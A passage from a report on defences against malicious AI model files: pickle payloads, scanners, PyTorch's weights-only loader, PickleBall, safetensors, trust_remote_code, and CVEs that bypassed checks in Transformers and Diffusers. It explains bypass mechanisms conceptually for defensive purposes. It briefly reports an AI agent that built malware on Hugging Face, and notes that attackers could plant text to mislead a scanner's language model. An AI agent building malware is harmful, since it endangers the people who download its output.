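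The totals also depend on what a search covers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported only five malicious models in a November scan of 3,273,389 repositories, a few weeks after Pluto had reported 31 repositories from a single campaign. These numbers don't show that the hub had become safer since 2024, because the searches looked for different things and hubs delete malicious models once someone reports them. Casey and colleagues searched only the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 repositories and gave a margin of error of 2%, but that margin assumes a random sample. The most popular models may well be safer than the rest, since more people examine them, or more attractive to an attacker who can steal the owner's login.

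Outside researchers also cannot see much of the world's model sharing. MalHug excluded about 55,000 models on Hugging Face, 7% of the total, because their owners had restricted access. Many companies keep models on internal hubs, which none of these studies covers. A malicious file that an attacker sent directly to one company would not appear in any of the totals.

The number of times a malicious model was downloaded does not show how many people it harmed. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described an imitation of a model released by OpenAI. The attacker had copied the original's description almost word for word, and the repository reached Hugging Face's list of trending models with over 200,000 downloads. But downloading the files did not start the malware, which stole information from Windows computers. HiddenLayer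 addressed its warning to people who had also run a script from the repository.

| Upload | Reported downloads | What started the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | 108 in three days | Loading the pickle file |
| Imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Over 200,000 | Running a script from the repository |
| Most popular fake Qwen2 model, autumn 2026 | 28,412 | Loading the model with repository code allowed |

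The number of victims could be far below the number of downloads. One server may fetch the same model many times, and some downloads come from researchers studying the malware. Pluto's researchers warned that their figure was not a count of infected servers. In the November 2026 campaign that an AI agent ran on Hugging Face, JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent back data from any real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

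A download count can also be too low. A company such as Ant Group may download a model once and supply it to many employees from its own mirror, and Hugging Face would have no record of those later copies. When Casey and colleagues used the hub's counter in 2024, it covered only the previous 30 days, so a malicious model that had been popular a year earlier could have shown hardly any downloads.

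## PickleBall and other defences for loading model files

To keep an attacker's code from running, a team that wants to use a stranger's model can scan the file before loading it or use a restricted loader, which refuses any callable not on an approved list. PyTorch's weights-only loader and PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues published in 2025, are both restricted loaders. The team can also accept only formats such as safetensors, which store numbers and no instructions. Each defence relies on assumptions that an attacker may be able to break.

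| Defence | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Reads the file without loading it and looks for suspicious callables | The scanner knows which callables are dangerous and finds every instruction the loader would run |
| Weights-only loader | Calls only functions that PyTorch's developers approved | The approved functions are harmless, and the loader itself has no serious bugs |
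| PickleBall | Works out from a library's source code which callables its models need, and refuses the rest | The library is trustworthy, and an attacker cannot do harm with the callables it needs |
| Safetensors | Stores only numbers and a description of them | The program that reads the file has no serious bugs |

### How many models still use pickle

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. If everyone had switched to it, the other three defences would hardly be needed. Kellas and colleagues measured its adoption ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last measurement, in March 2025, about 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained pickle files.

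Those repositories had 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between programs that read pickle. About 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of these users may never have loaded the pickle version. The other 400 million or so were from repositories that offered only pickle.

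Pickle is less common in newer repositories. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The 44.9% reported by Kellas and colleagues covers repositories of every age, including older ones still on the hub, so the two figures do not measure a decline over time. The methods also differed, as Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by their extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues tested the doubtful ones and excluded 580 files that did not need pickle to load.

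Even the new repositories included pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. Most large language models now come in safer formats, but Kellas and colleagues found that people who adapt them sometimes add a pickle file to record the training settings. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new file.

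### Scanners

*PickleFuzzer* describes scanners as the most widely deployed protection against malicious pickles. Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, runs several and shows their warnings on its website. One of them, Picklescan, began as a project by Matthieu Maitre, and Hugging Face developed it with Microsoft. Scanners are popular partly because developers can go on saving models as before and users can load them with their usual code.

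A scanner finds the callables in a file and checks them against a list. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist of callables known to be dangerous, so it will miss an attack that uses a dangerous function nobody has listed. Fickling uses an allowlist of harmless callables and flags everything else, which produces more false alarms. Picklescan uses both kinds of list.

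Neither kind of list can separate a callable's good uses from its bad ones. Python's `getattr`, for example, can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but models from YOLO, a family of programs that find objects in pictures, use it to rebuild the part that does the detecting. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` for this harmless purpose. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, carried the label "caution". Users may well stop reading warnings when so many are about harmless files.

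Checking a warning properly takes work. When Hugging Face's scanner warned about a model from flair, a text analysis library, Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and then the library's source code before they could conclude that the model was harmless. The model had been downloaded more than a million times, and probably few of the people who downloaded it did the same check.

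Qin and colleagues compared the scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They also tested their own scanner, DITTO.

| Scanner | Files it could analyse | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns include only the files that each scanner could analyse. Fickling's result looks strange because its default list approves only a few basic Python functions, and almost every real model needs others. A warning from Fickling therefore means little more than that the file is a pickle.

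In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners at eBay on pickle and PyTorch files built for the test, and counted "no verdict" as a separate result. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one in only 67 of 135 labelled cases (49.6%). It left 48 of the 70 malicious cases undecided. ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, reached a verdict every time and caught all 70, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless cases. Because the files were artificial, these rates may not carry over to real models. A team should still make sure that its software does not treat an unfinished scan as a pass.

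DITTO is meant to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses a callable. It follows the pickle instructions without executing the risky ones, keeps the steps that involve unapproved callables, and uses a language model to judge whether those steps look like rebuilding a model. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners in the test.

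The results depended heavily on the language model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could put text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would resist a skilled attacker.

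Good scores on known files may not predict how well scanners stop attackers who have studied them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) showed that in most cases such an attacker could get malicious pickle files past even the best scanner tested.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

The weights-only loader reads ordinary pickle files but, unlike Python's own loader, imports nothing new. It calls only the functions needed to rebuild tensors, the dictionaries that hold them, and some basic data types. If a file names a function that starts other programs, loading stops with an error before that function runs.

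In November 2022, PyTorch's developers added this loader as an option in version 1.13. It has been the default since version 2.6, unless a program supplies its own pickle module.

The short list works well for a file that holds only a dictionary of weights, which is what PyTorch's documentation recommends saving. It works less well when a developer has saved the whole model as a Python object, because the file then refers to classes from the developer's own library. Kellas and colleagues selected the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 pickle-only repositories, of which they could analyse 1,426, and compared the callables in each file with PyTorch's list. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one file needed a callable the loader would reject. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the callables missing from the list came from widely used libraries such as NumPy.

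An engineer whose model fails to load gets an error message with suggestions to either switch off the restriction, which allows any code in the file to run, or add the missing callable to the approved list. PyTorch's developers advise doing either only if the engineer trusts the source of the file. Adding a single callable is safer, but the engineer has to judge whether a function with an unfamiliar name could do harm.

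Sometimes a library's developers have already switched the restriction off. Flair's developers did so in their loading code because flair models could not load with it on. An engineer can therefore have an up-to-date copy of PyTorch, leave every setting alone and still load a file with no protection. To prevent this, a team can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which imposes the restriction on every PyTorch load, including those inside other people's libraries. Models like flair's will then fail to load, rather than load unprotected without the team knowing.

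A flaw in the restriction came to light in April 2025. The researcher Ji'an Zhou proved that a malicious file could run commands even with the weights-only setting on, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), which rates the flaw critical. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434*, in the US government's vulnerability database, lists version 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. The restriction was off by default in the affected versions, so the flaw exposed users who had switched it on because they knew that ordinary loading was dangerous.

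A different flaw followed in January 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt memory during weights-only loading and might then run code. PyTorch's developers fixed this in version 2.10.0. A list of approved callables does not protect against such a bug, because the fault is in how the loader itself handles data.

According to PyTorch's documentation, the setting "narrows the surface" for remote code execution, but memory corruption may still be possible. The setting also does not stop a file from crashing the program or using up the computer's resources. A file can even cause problems after it has loaded. For example, it may contain a tensor of positions that point outside the array they refer to, and a later program that uses those positions without checking them may read or write the wrong part of memory. The loader is still worth using because exploiting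 a memory bug is much harder than naming a function, but a team that relies on it has to keep PyTorch up to date.

### How PickleBall builds its list

A single approved list for all PyTorch models will always omit callables that some of them need, and adding every library's callables would give attackers more to exploit. PickleBall gives each library its own list. Kellas and colleagues reasoned that a library's source code shows what its models contain, so a program can use it to work out which callables a benign file would need. This also avoids relying on the model file, which an attacker may have written.

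Suppose the road-sign model comes from a library that defines a class called `SignModel`, and each `SignModel` object contains layers and a table of labels. PickleBall would proceed as follows:

1. The user, or the library's developer, supplies the library's source code and the name of the class.
2. PickleBall checks whether `SignModel` has a `__reduce__` method, which would name a function for the loader to call. It has none, so PickleBall adds the class to a list of allowed imports. It then puts the classes of the layers and labels in a queue, along with any subclasses of `SignModel`.
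3. PickleBall treats each class in the queue in the same way. When it reaches the tensor class, which does have a `__reduce__` method, it finds the function that the method returns. It adds this function to the allowed imports and also to a list of allowed calls.
4. When the queue is empty, the two lists form the policy for `SignModel` files. A modified version of Python's pickle module enforces the policy each time someone loads one.

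A malicious `SignModel` file that names a function for starting programs will fail, because the library's definition of a road-sign model doesn't require that function.

Keeping separate lists of allowed imports and callable functions limits the damage if the analysis allows too much. Across the 16 libraries that Kellas and colleagues studied, the policies allowed 767 to 1,816 imports, although the models from any one library used at most 63. Many of the allowed imports are classes from which the loader may create an empty object. The list of functions that a file may call had only 61 to 64 entries.

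The analysis can also miss an import that a harmless model needs, because Python lets a program attach new data to an object at any time and the program that trained the model is usually not public. When a file names an import that is not on the list, PickleBall therefore substitutes an inert placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. For instance, model files often contain training records that don't affect the model's output, and the model can work normally with a placeholder in their place.

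### The test on 336 models

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from the 16 libraries and on 84 malicious files. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious files, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. They counted a harmless model as a success only if it loaded and gave the same answer to a test input as it did when loaded without restrictions.

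The PickleBall paper tested the weights-only loader and two scanners, ModelScan and a tool from Casey and colleagues that the paper calls ModelTracer, on the same files. ModelTracer loads a file and watches for four kinds of request to the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. A payload may already have run by the time ModelTracer raises an alarm, so anyone who uses it needs an isolated computer.

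The table's last two columns apply each tool's results to a team that loads 1,000 pickle models, 10 of them malicious. Malicious models are much rarer than that on Hugging Face, but the higher rate makes both kinds of error visible.

| Tool | Malicious files stopped or flagged, of 84 | Harmless models accepted, of 252 | Malicious models let through, of 10 | Harmless models held up, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
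| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) | about 1 | about 63 |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) | about 5 | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) | 0 | about 373 |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) | 0 | about 200 |

ModelScan would give the team about 72 warnings to investigate. About nine would be real, and one malicious model would still get through. ModelTracer would raise no false alarms, but it would miss nearly half of the attacks, partly because it ignores payloads that only read or write files. The two loaders would block every malicious model but also refuse many harmless ones. If each refusal took 15 minutes to investigate, the team would spend about 96 hours on refusals with the weights-only loader and about 53 with PickleBall.

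The time spent investigating harmless refusals can also weaken security. A refused malicious file produces much the same kind of error as a refused harmless one, and only about one in 38 files refused by the weights-only loader would be malicious, or one in 21 refused by PickleBall. An engineer who has investigated 30 refusals and found nothing may start switching the restriction off whenever a model fails to load. If the whole team did this, all ten malicious models would run.

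Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that about one model in 7,800 was malicious. At that rate, a random sample of a thousand models would contain no malicious ones about seven times in eight, and a tool would reject about as many harmless models either way. For most teams, then, almost every alarm is false, and whether people keep using a tool depends a lot on how many harmless models it accepts.

The results also varied widely between libraries, which the averages don't show. The 95 harmless models that the weights-only loader refused all came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote (a library for audio) and two versions of YOLO. It loaded every model from the other 12. Both loaders accepted all 76 models from sentence_transformers, a popular library for comparing texts, so a team that uses only that library could expect either loader to accept its models. Of the 51 YOLOv11 models, the weights-only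 loader accepted none and PickleBall accepted only 15.

The weights-only loader refused 37.7% of the harmless models in the PickleBall evaluation but would have refused files in only 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories. The rates differ because Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that define their own model classes, which PickleBall is designed to handle. For a team with a more typical mix of models, the lower figure is probably the better guide, and the loader would refuse files in about 154 of 1,000 pickle-only repositories. Of 1,000 new and popular repositories of all kinds, only about 93 would contain pickle.

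PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models that the weights-only loader rejected, but failed on two that the weights-only loader accepted. Many of its failures have mundane causes. For example, some YOLO files refer to the same part of the library by two different names, and PickleBall recognises only one. Better engineering could probably fix many of these failures.

The perfect score on malicious files is less informative than it looks. The payloads called functions such as `eval`, which runs any text as Python code, and no library in the test needs these to rebuild a model. Leaving such a function off the list stops every attack that depends on it, however many the test includes. The files also came from attackers who had no reason to expect PickleBall, so the result does not show how it would fare against someone who had read its policy. At least one of the 84 "malicious" files was mislabelled.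 Qin and colleagues later ran it in an isolated environment and found it harmless. Correcting this would change the rates only slightly.

PickleBall increased pickle loading time by an average of 2.62% and a median of 1.75%, or less than half a millisecond. Kellas and colleagues compared it with the version of pickle written in Python, which is slower than the optimised C version, so a program that normally uses the C version could slow down by more. Building a policy took between 9 and 30 seconds, and a team has to rebuild it only when the library changes.

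### What PickleBall leaves open

PickleBall's protection depends on the library being trustworthy. If an attacker publishes a malicious model together with a malicious library for loading it, PickleBall will analyse the attacker's source code and approve whatever callables that code uses. The attacker may not even need the model file, since installing or importing the library can itself run code. The user also has to know the model's library and class before loading it, but model descriptions on Hugging Face usually give this information.

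The 60 or so functions that a file may still call pose a harder problem. PickleBall checks which functions a file calls, but not whether the arguments or the order of the calls make sense, so an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do something they weren't designed to do. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader, and they left its possibility as an open question. PickleBall uses the weights-only loader's list for PyTorch's own classes instead of working out its own, so if someone finds a harmful combination on that list, PickleBall may well be vulnerable to it too.

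PickleBall is also still a research tool. Kellas and colleagues had to edit five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing about 10 to 100 lines of source code in each, before their analysis could process them. They expect better analysis software to remove this step. Until then, the weights-only loader would be much easier for an ordinary team to adopt because it is already part of PyTorch.

PickleBall covers only the pickle instructions in a model file, so it checks neither the weights nor any Python files that accompany them.

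### What safetensors guarantees

A safetensors file needs no approved list, because it has no instructions that import or call functions. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes adding encryption to the format, describes a safetensors file as a short prefix, a JSON header and the raw numbers. The header gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and location in the file. To rebuild the first tensor of a Llama model, a safetensors loader uses the same facts as the pickle machine, but it reads them as plain data. The code that builds the tensor is therefore always the loader's own.

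Loading the file will therefore not run code from it, as long as the loader handles the data correctly. An attacker could still look for a bug in the loader, perhaps with a header that gives impossible sizes or locations, so the quality of the library's code matters. Its backers paid for an outside review.

Hugging Face ordered the review together with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the company Stability AI. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* on 3 May that year. They worked for Trail of Bits, the firm behind Fickling, and the review took two weeks of effort, according to the firm's *SafeTensors* (2023). Satisfied with the results, all three organisations announced in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that they would move towards making safetensors their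 default for saved models.

The auditors reviewed the safetensors library, which writes and reads the files. Two weeks is reasonable for a small library with a simple format, and that simplicity is itself a good reason for confidence. But a review from 2023 does not cover code added since, or other programs that read safetensors files with their own code. In April 2026 Hugging Face contributed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), so the format now has the same institutional home as PyTorch.

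The extra security of safetensors does not make loading slower. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) found that, across 11 models, safetensors files loaded between 1.24 and 1.87 times as fast as pickle files. For the largest, an 18-gibibyte Llama checkpoint, this saved about six seconds. Pickle was faster at saving files of about one gibibyte or more, by up to eight seconds. That could matter to a lab that saves a large model often during training, but it makes little difference to an engineer who downloads a finished one.

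Safetensors does not guarantee anything about what a model has learned. The format returns exactly the numbers that someone saved, and a backdoor consists of such numbers, so a backdoored road-sign model keeps its backdoor when someone converts it from pickle to safetensors. Reviewing every line of the library would not have told the auditors whether a model had a backdoor, because the library handles backdoored and clean weights in the same way. To find the backdoor, the engineer would have to study the weights or test how the model behaves.

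A safetensors file also leaves out the architecture, so loading the model may still involve running Python files from its repository.

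## Python code shipped alongside the model

Hugging Face's libraries run repository code, the Python files published with a model, only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. If the road-sign model has a new layer that the lab designed, the engineer has to turn this setting on to use the model. An attacker can publish such files too, without knowing anything about pickle.

### How a library finds and runs the files

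Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running published models, contains the code for many architectures. A repository for a model that uses one of these architectures needs only a settings file, `config.json`, that names it. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a custom model's modelling code comes from outside the library. Siddiq and colleagues give several reasons developers write their own code, including input data from a specialised field and calculations tuned to particular hardware.

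The developer of a custom model publishes two main Python files, as Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains. One defines the settings that describe the architecture, such as the number of layers, and the other defines the layers and the calculations inside them. An entry in `config.json` called `auto_map` lists the classes that the library should take from these files. When the engineer loads the road-sign model, the library works through these steps:

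1. It downloads `config.json` and finds that the model needs the lab's own classes.
2. It checks `trust_remote_code`. If the setting is off, which is the default, the library refuses to run the lab's files.
3. If the setting is on, it downloads the Python files and imports them. Importing a Python file runs the instructions in it, so a payload can run at this point.
4. It uses the lab's classes to build a model with random weights.
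5. It replaces the random weights with the trained ones.

A safe weight format does not help, because the library loads the trained weights last. Transformers picks safetensors over pickle whenever a repository offers both, but the payload has already run by the time the library opens the safetensors file, even if that file is sound. The attack also works if the repository contains no weights, since loading would fail only at step 5, after the payload has run.

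Turning the setting on runs the code in the files with all of the engineer's permissions. The engineer cannot use the setting to allow the new layer but block the same file from reading passwords or opening a network connection.

The permission can also cover code added to the repository later. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library loads the repository's main branch unless the engineer specifies a version. That branch usually holds the latest files, so an engineer who reads every line today may run different lines next month, for instance if somebody steals the lab's login and changes the code. Hugging Face therefore recommends pinning a revision by giving the library the identifier of one saved state of the repository. This keeps later changes out, but the engineer still has to decide whether the pinned version is harmless.

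### Repository code on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues measured how common repository code is on five hubs: Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. They then ran four tools on the code. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL are static analysers, which look for weaknesses in a program without running it. YARA compares files with known patterns, many of them taken from malware. The last four columns show the share of repositories with custom code in which each tool found something.

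| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% | 11.5% |

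The 1.74% on Hugging Face is a small share of a very large hub. It is also approximate, because the researchers identified models that need custom code by a tag or by file names. A repository with a leftover Python file of the right name would count even if the model could load without it. The two 100% figures reflect how those hubs work. OpenMMLab has its own loading library, so the researchers included all of its repositories.

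Many Python files in these repositories never run when the model loads, such as training scripts or old utilities that the developer forgot to delete. To exclude them, the researchers started from the files that a library opens first and traced which other files and functions these could call. Of 128,487 Python files, 67,009 (52%) were reachable, and the security analysis covered only those. The tracing may miss imports that a program chooses while it is running, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

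Repository code has become more common on Hugging Face. Developers created dozens of repositories containing it each month in late 2022, and 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link that peak to two big releases, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, after which people published thousands of adapted versions. The timing fits Llama 4, released on 5 April, better than Qwen3, released on 29 April with only two days left to affect the month's total. About 64% of the custom models on Hugging Face generate text, so users of chatbots and similar systems are the most likely to encounter the setting.

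### Weak code and malicious code

Most of the tools' findings were careless programming. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's roughly 95,000 findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program if an assumption is false. Programmers often use them in testing, but they make poor safety checks because a user can run Python in a mode that skips them. An `assert` statement does not by itself help an attacker. The most common high-severity finding appeared 56 times.

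In Siddiq and colleagues' study, Bandit flagged about 11% of repositories across all five hubs and found nothing in more than nine out of ten of those on Hugging Face. These counts don't strongly support their conclusion that "most repositories" have weak defensive coding.

CodeQL's results were even more lopsided, with more than 98% of its alerts on Hugging Face concerning timing attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long a program takes to compare it with a guess. Code for building a neural network has no obvious reason to compare secrets 34,000 times. One possible explanation is that an analyser that relies on names could confuse the "tokens" that language models process, which are fragments of text, with security tokens, which are a kind of password. Siddiq and colleagues accept that many of these alerts may not be exploitable.

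Nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses Semgrep classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe deserialisation, mainly through pickle. So a repository can offer its weights as safetensors and still include a Python file that opens a pickle. Semgrep also found 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as code.

Suppose the road-sign lab, meaning no harm, writes code that loads its table of labels from a pickle file. The engineer is safe as long as the table is genuine, but anyone who replaces it can run a program on the engineer's computer. A static analyser can find this weakness. A malicious file may contain no such weakness. It might read a password file and send the contents to a web address, but harmless programs also read files and send web requests.

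YARA was the tool most likely to recognise malware, but about 83% of its matches on Hugging Face came from a rule for a 3D graphics file format. Other rules matched code that checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use to study malware. Some malware makes this check to avoid being studied, but plenty of legitimate software makes it too. Two of these rules each matched exactly 1,260 times on Hugging Face, which suggests that the same files triggered both. Siddiq and colleagues describe the matches as indicators "rather than clear evidence of embedded malware".

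Four scanners that look for malicious model files, including Picklescan and ModelScan, flagged nothing in the reachable code. This is weak evidence that the code was safe, because these scanners mostly examine stored model files rather than the Python beside them. The most popular fake Qwen2 repository passed Hugging Face's checks for a similar reason.

### What the hubs do about it

Only Hugging Face, among the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues compared, had comprehensive automated scanning by October 2025. It checks for known malware, dangerous pickles and accidentally included passwords each time a developer uploads a change. It also shows warnings about repository code and gives some organisations a "verified" badge, which confirms who owns the account, not that anyone has reviewed the code.

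OpenMMLab has no documented scanner, but its maintainers review every contribution before accepting it. They can do this for 16 repositories, but nobody could review everything uploaded to Hugging Face. PyTorch Hub leaves the decision to the user. Its `trust_repo` setting can prompt for confirmation before loading, and its documentation warns that "models are programs". ModelScope warns users only after they have downloaded a model, and OpenCSG documents neither scanning nor specific warnings about repository code.

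None of the five hubs runs repository code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that would keep a payload away from the user's files. Even if a hub did, an engineer who loads the model on a laptop would still need a sandbox on the laptop, because the code runs there.

### How developers understand the setting

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions of `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`, and grouped the concerns into six themes:

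- **Compatibility:** a model fails to load, often because another program does not pass the setting on or the installed library is the wrong version.
- **Avoiding repository code:** developers refuse to turn the setting on, or a competition's rules forbid it.
- **Official support:** developers want the library's maintainers to adopt the custom code, so that nobody needs the setting.
- **Misconceptions:** developers misunderstand what the setting does.
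- **Security:** developers worry about malicious code, or cannot tell which files they are being asked to trust.
- **Documentation:** error messages mislead, or instructions don't explain where to put the setting.

The misconceptions are the most worrying for security. Some developers believed the setting only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision and thought doing one took care of the other. A developer with either belief could turn the setting on without realising that a stranger's program was about to run.

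Some of the developers who avoided the setting copied the repository and edited its files by hand. This can be safer if they read the code as they go, but it can also leave them maintaining a private copy that no longer receives fixes.

These discussions cannot show how many developers hold each view. GitHub issues and proposed code changes make up 85% of the sample, and the researchers kept them only if the setting's name appeared in the title. People also tend to post when something breaks, so complaints about loading errors are probably overrepresented. A developer who wrongly thinks the setting is harmless may have no reason to post.

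### The flaws in Transformers

With `trust_remote_code` off, an engineer expects Transformers to run only its own code. In 2026 researchers described several ways around this protection. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains one of them, CVE-2026-4372, which affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers with the optional `kernels` package installed.

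A kernel is a small program that speeds up one of a model's calculations, usually on a graphics processor. Transformers can download kernels from Hugging Face as Python packages and import them, and importing a package runs its code. An internal setting selects the kernel. The library's developers did not intend a model's author to control that setting, but Transformers copied the entries in `config.json` into its settings without checking for internal ones. An attacker could therefore publish an ordinary-looking model whose `config.json` selected the attacker's own kernel, and the kernel loader would run that kernel without checking `trust_remote_code`.

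The developers had seen part of the danger. Their code discarded the public version of the setting when reading `config.json` and removed the internal version when writing the file. But it did not block the internal version when reading the file, so a malicious `config.json` could still set it.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto reported it. `config.json` can no longer change that internal setting or a similar one, and kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection now require `trust_remote_code`. Pluto would have preferred that Hugging Face list the entries `config.json` may set rather than the ones it may not, but the `trust_remote_code` requirement should block an outside kernel even if an attacker finds another way to select one.

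Users had little chance of learning how urgent the update was. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in a line about routine kernel fixes, without a severity rating. The public vulnerability catalogue listed the flaw 81 days later, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) dates Pluto's announcement to 4 June. Nearly three months after the fix, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

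Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. That greatly overstates the number of computers at risk, because the attack also needed the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto replies that the package is common on servers with graphics processors, where an attacker would find the most valuable credentials. This is a fair point about how much harm each attack could do, but it doesn't change how many computers were exposed. There is no sign that anyone used the flaw before its publication. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 26 May, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372*.

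A second, simpler flaw was in the Transformers code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two pictures. In version 5.2.0, loading a LightGlue model could involve loading a second model inside it, and the library took the second model's `trust_remote_code` value from the downloaded `config.json`. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* explains that an attacker's file could therefore switch on the permission that the user had refused. INCIBE published the details in *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) on 3 June, a day before Pluto's announcement.

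### The flaws in Diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Such a model has several parts, and code called a pipeline coordinates them. Developers can publish a custom pipeline with a model, and running that pipeline is supposed to require `trust_remote_code`.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reported on 27 July that the library checked this permission only in the function that downloads a model. A later step chose the pipeline again and loaded it without repeating the check. To bypass the check, an attacker only had to make the two steps choose different pipelines. The severity scores below are out of 10.

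| Flaw | Severity | What the check looked at | What the loader could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | Whether anyone had asked for a custom pipeline | A file whose name the loader built by mistake when nobody had asked for one |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The settings file at the first request to the hub | Code added to the repository before the second request |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The main repository's list of files, or nothing if the model was already on disk | Code from another repository or from the folder on disk |

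To exploit the second flaw, an attacker had to change the repository between two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zaban and Shani's tests. An attacker couldn't reliably hit one chosen victim this way, but might catch some of the people downloading a popular repository by briefly changing it from time to time. The attack failed if the victim already had all the files.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three related cases, which another researcher reported. In two of them, the user had to name the attacker's repository as the source of a custom pipeline, so the attacker first had to persuade the user to choose it. The third required less persuasion, because Diffusers skipped the `trust_remote_code` check for local folders. If an engineer downloaded a repository and loaded it from disk, Diffusers ran any custom components in it, even with `trust_remote_code` off.

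Zaban and Shani attribute every case to a gap between the time of the check and the time of use. This describes the 0.3-second attack well, but the others would work however quickly the library acted. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) better explains the three related cases by attributing them to a check placed in the download function instead of at the point where Diffusers loads code. Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April, moved the check to the function that handles every such load. All earlier versions are vulnerable to CVE-2026-44513, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-41* (2026) lists version 0.37.0 as affected by CVE-2026-44827.

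The flaws in both libraries have the same general cause. Programmers have to check `trust_remote_code` at every point where a library might run outside code, and they can miss one. New features, such as the kernel loader, make a missed check more likely. PyTorch's weights-only setting failed in a similar way in 2025.

Turning the setting on can create a similar problem. Zaban and Shani found that some parts of Transformers fetched a model's settings and then its Python files without checking that both came from the same version. The code that ran could then be newer than the code the user had agreed to. Transformers printed a warning but ran the new code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

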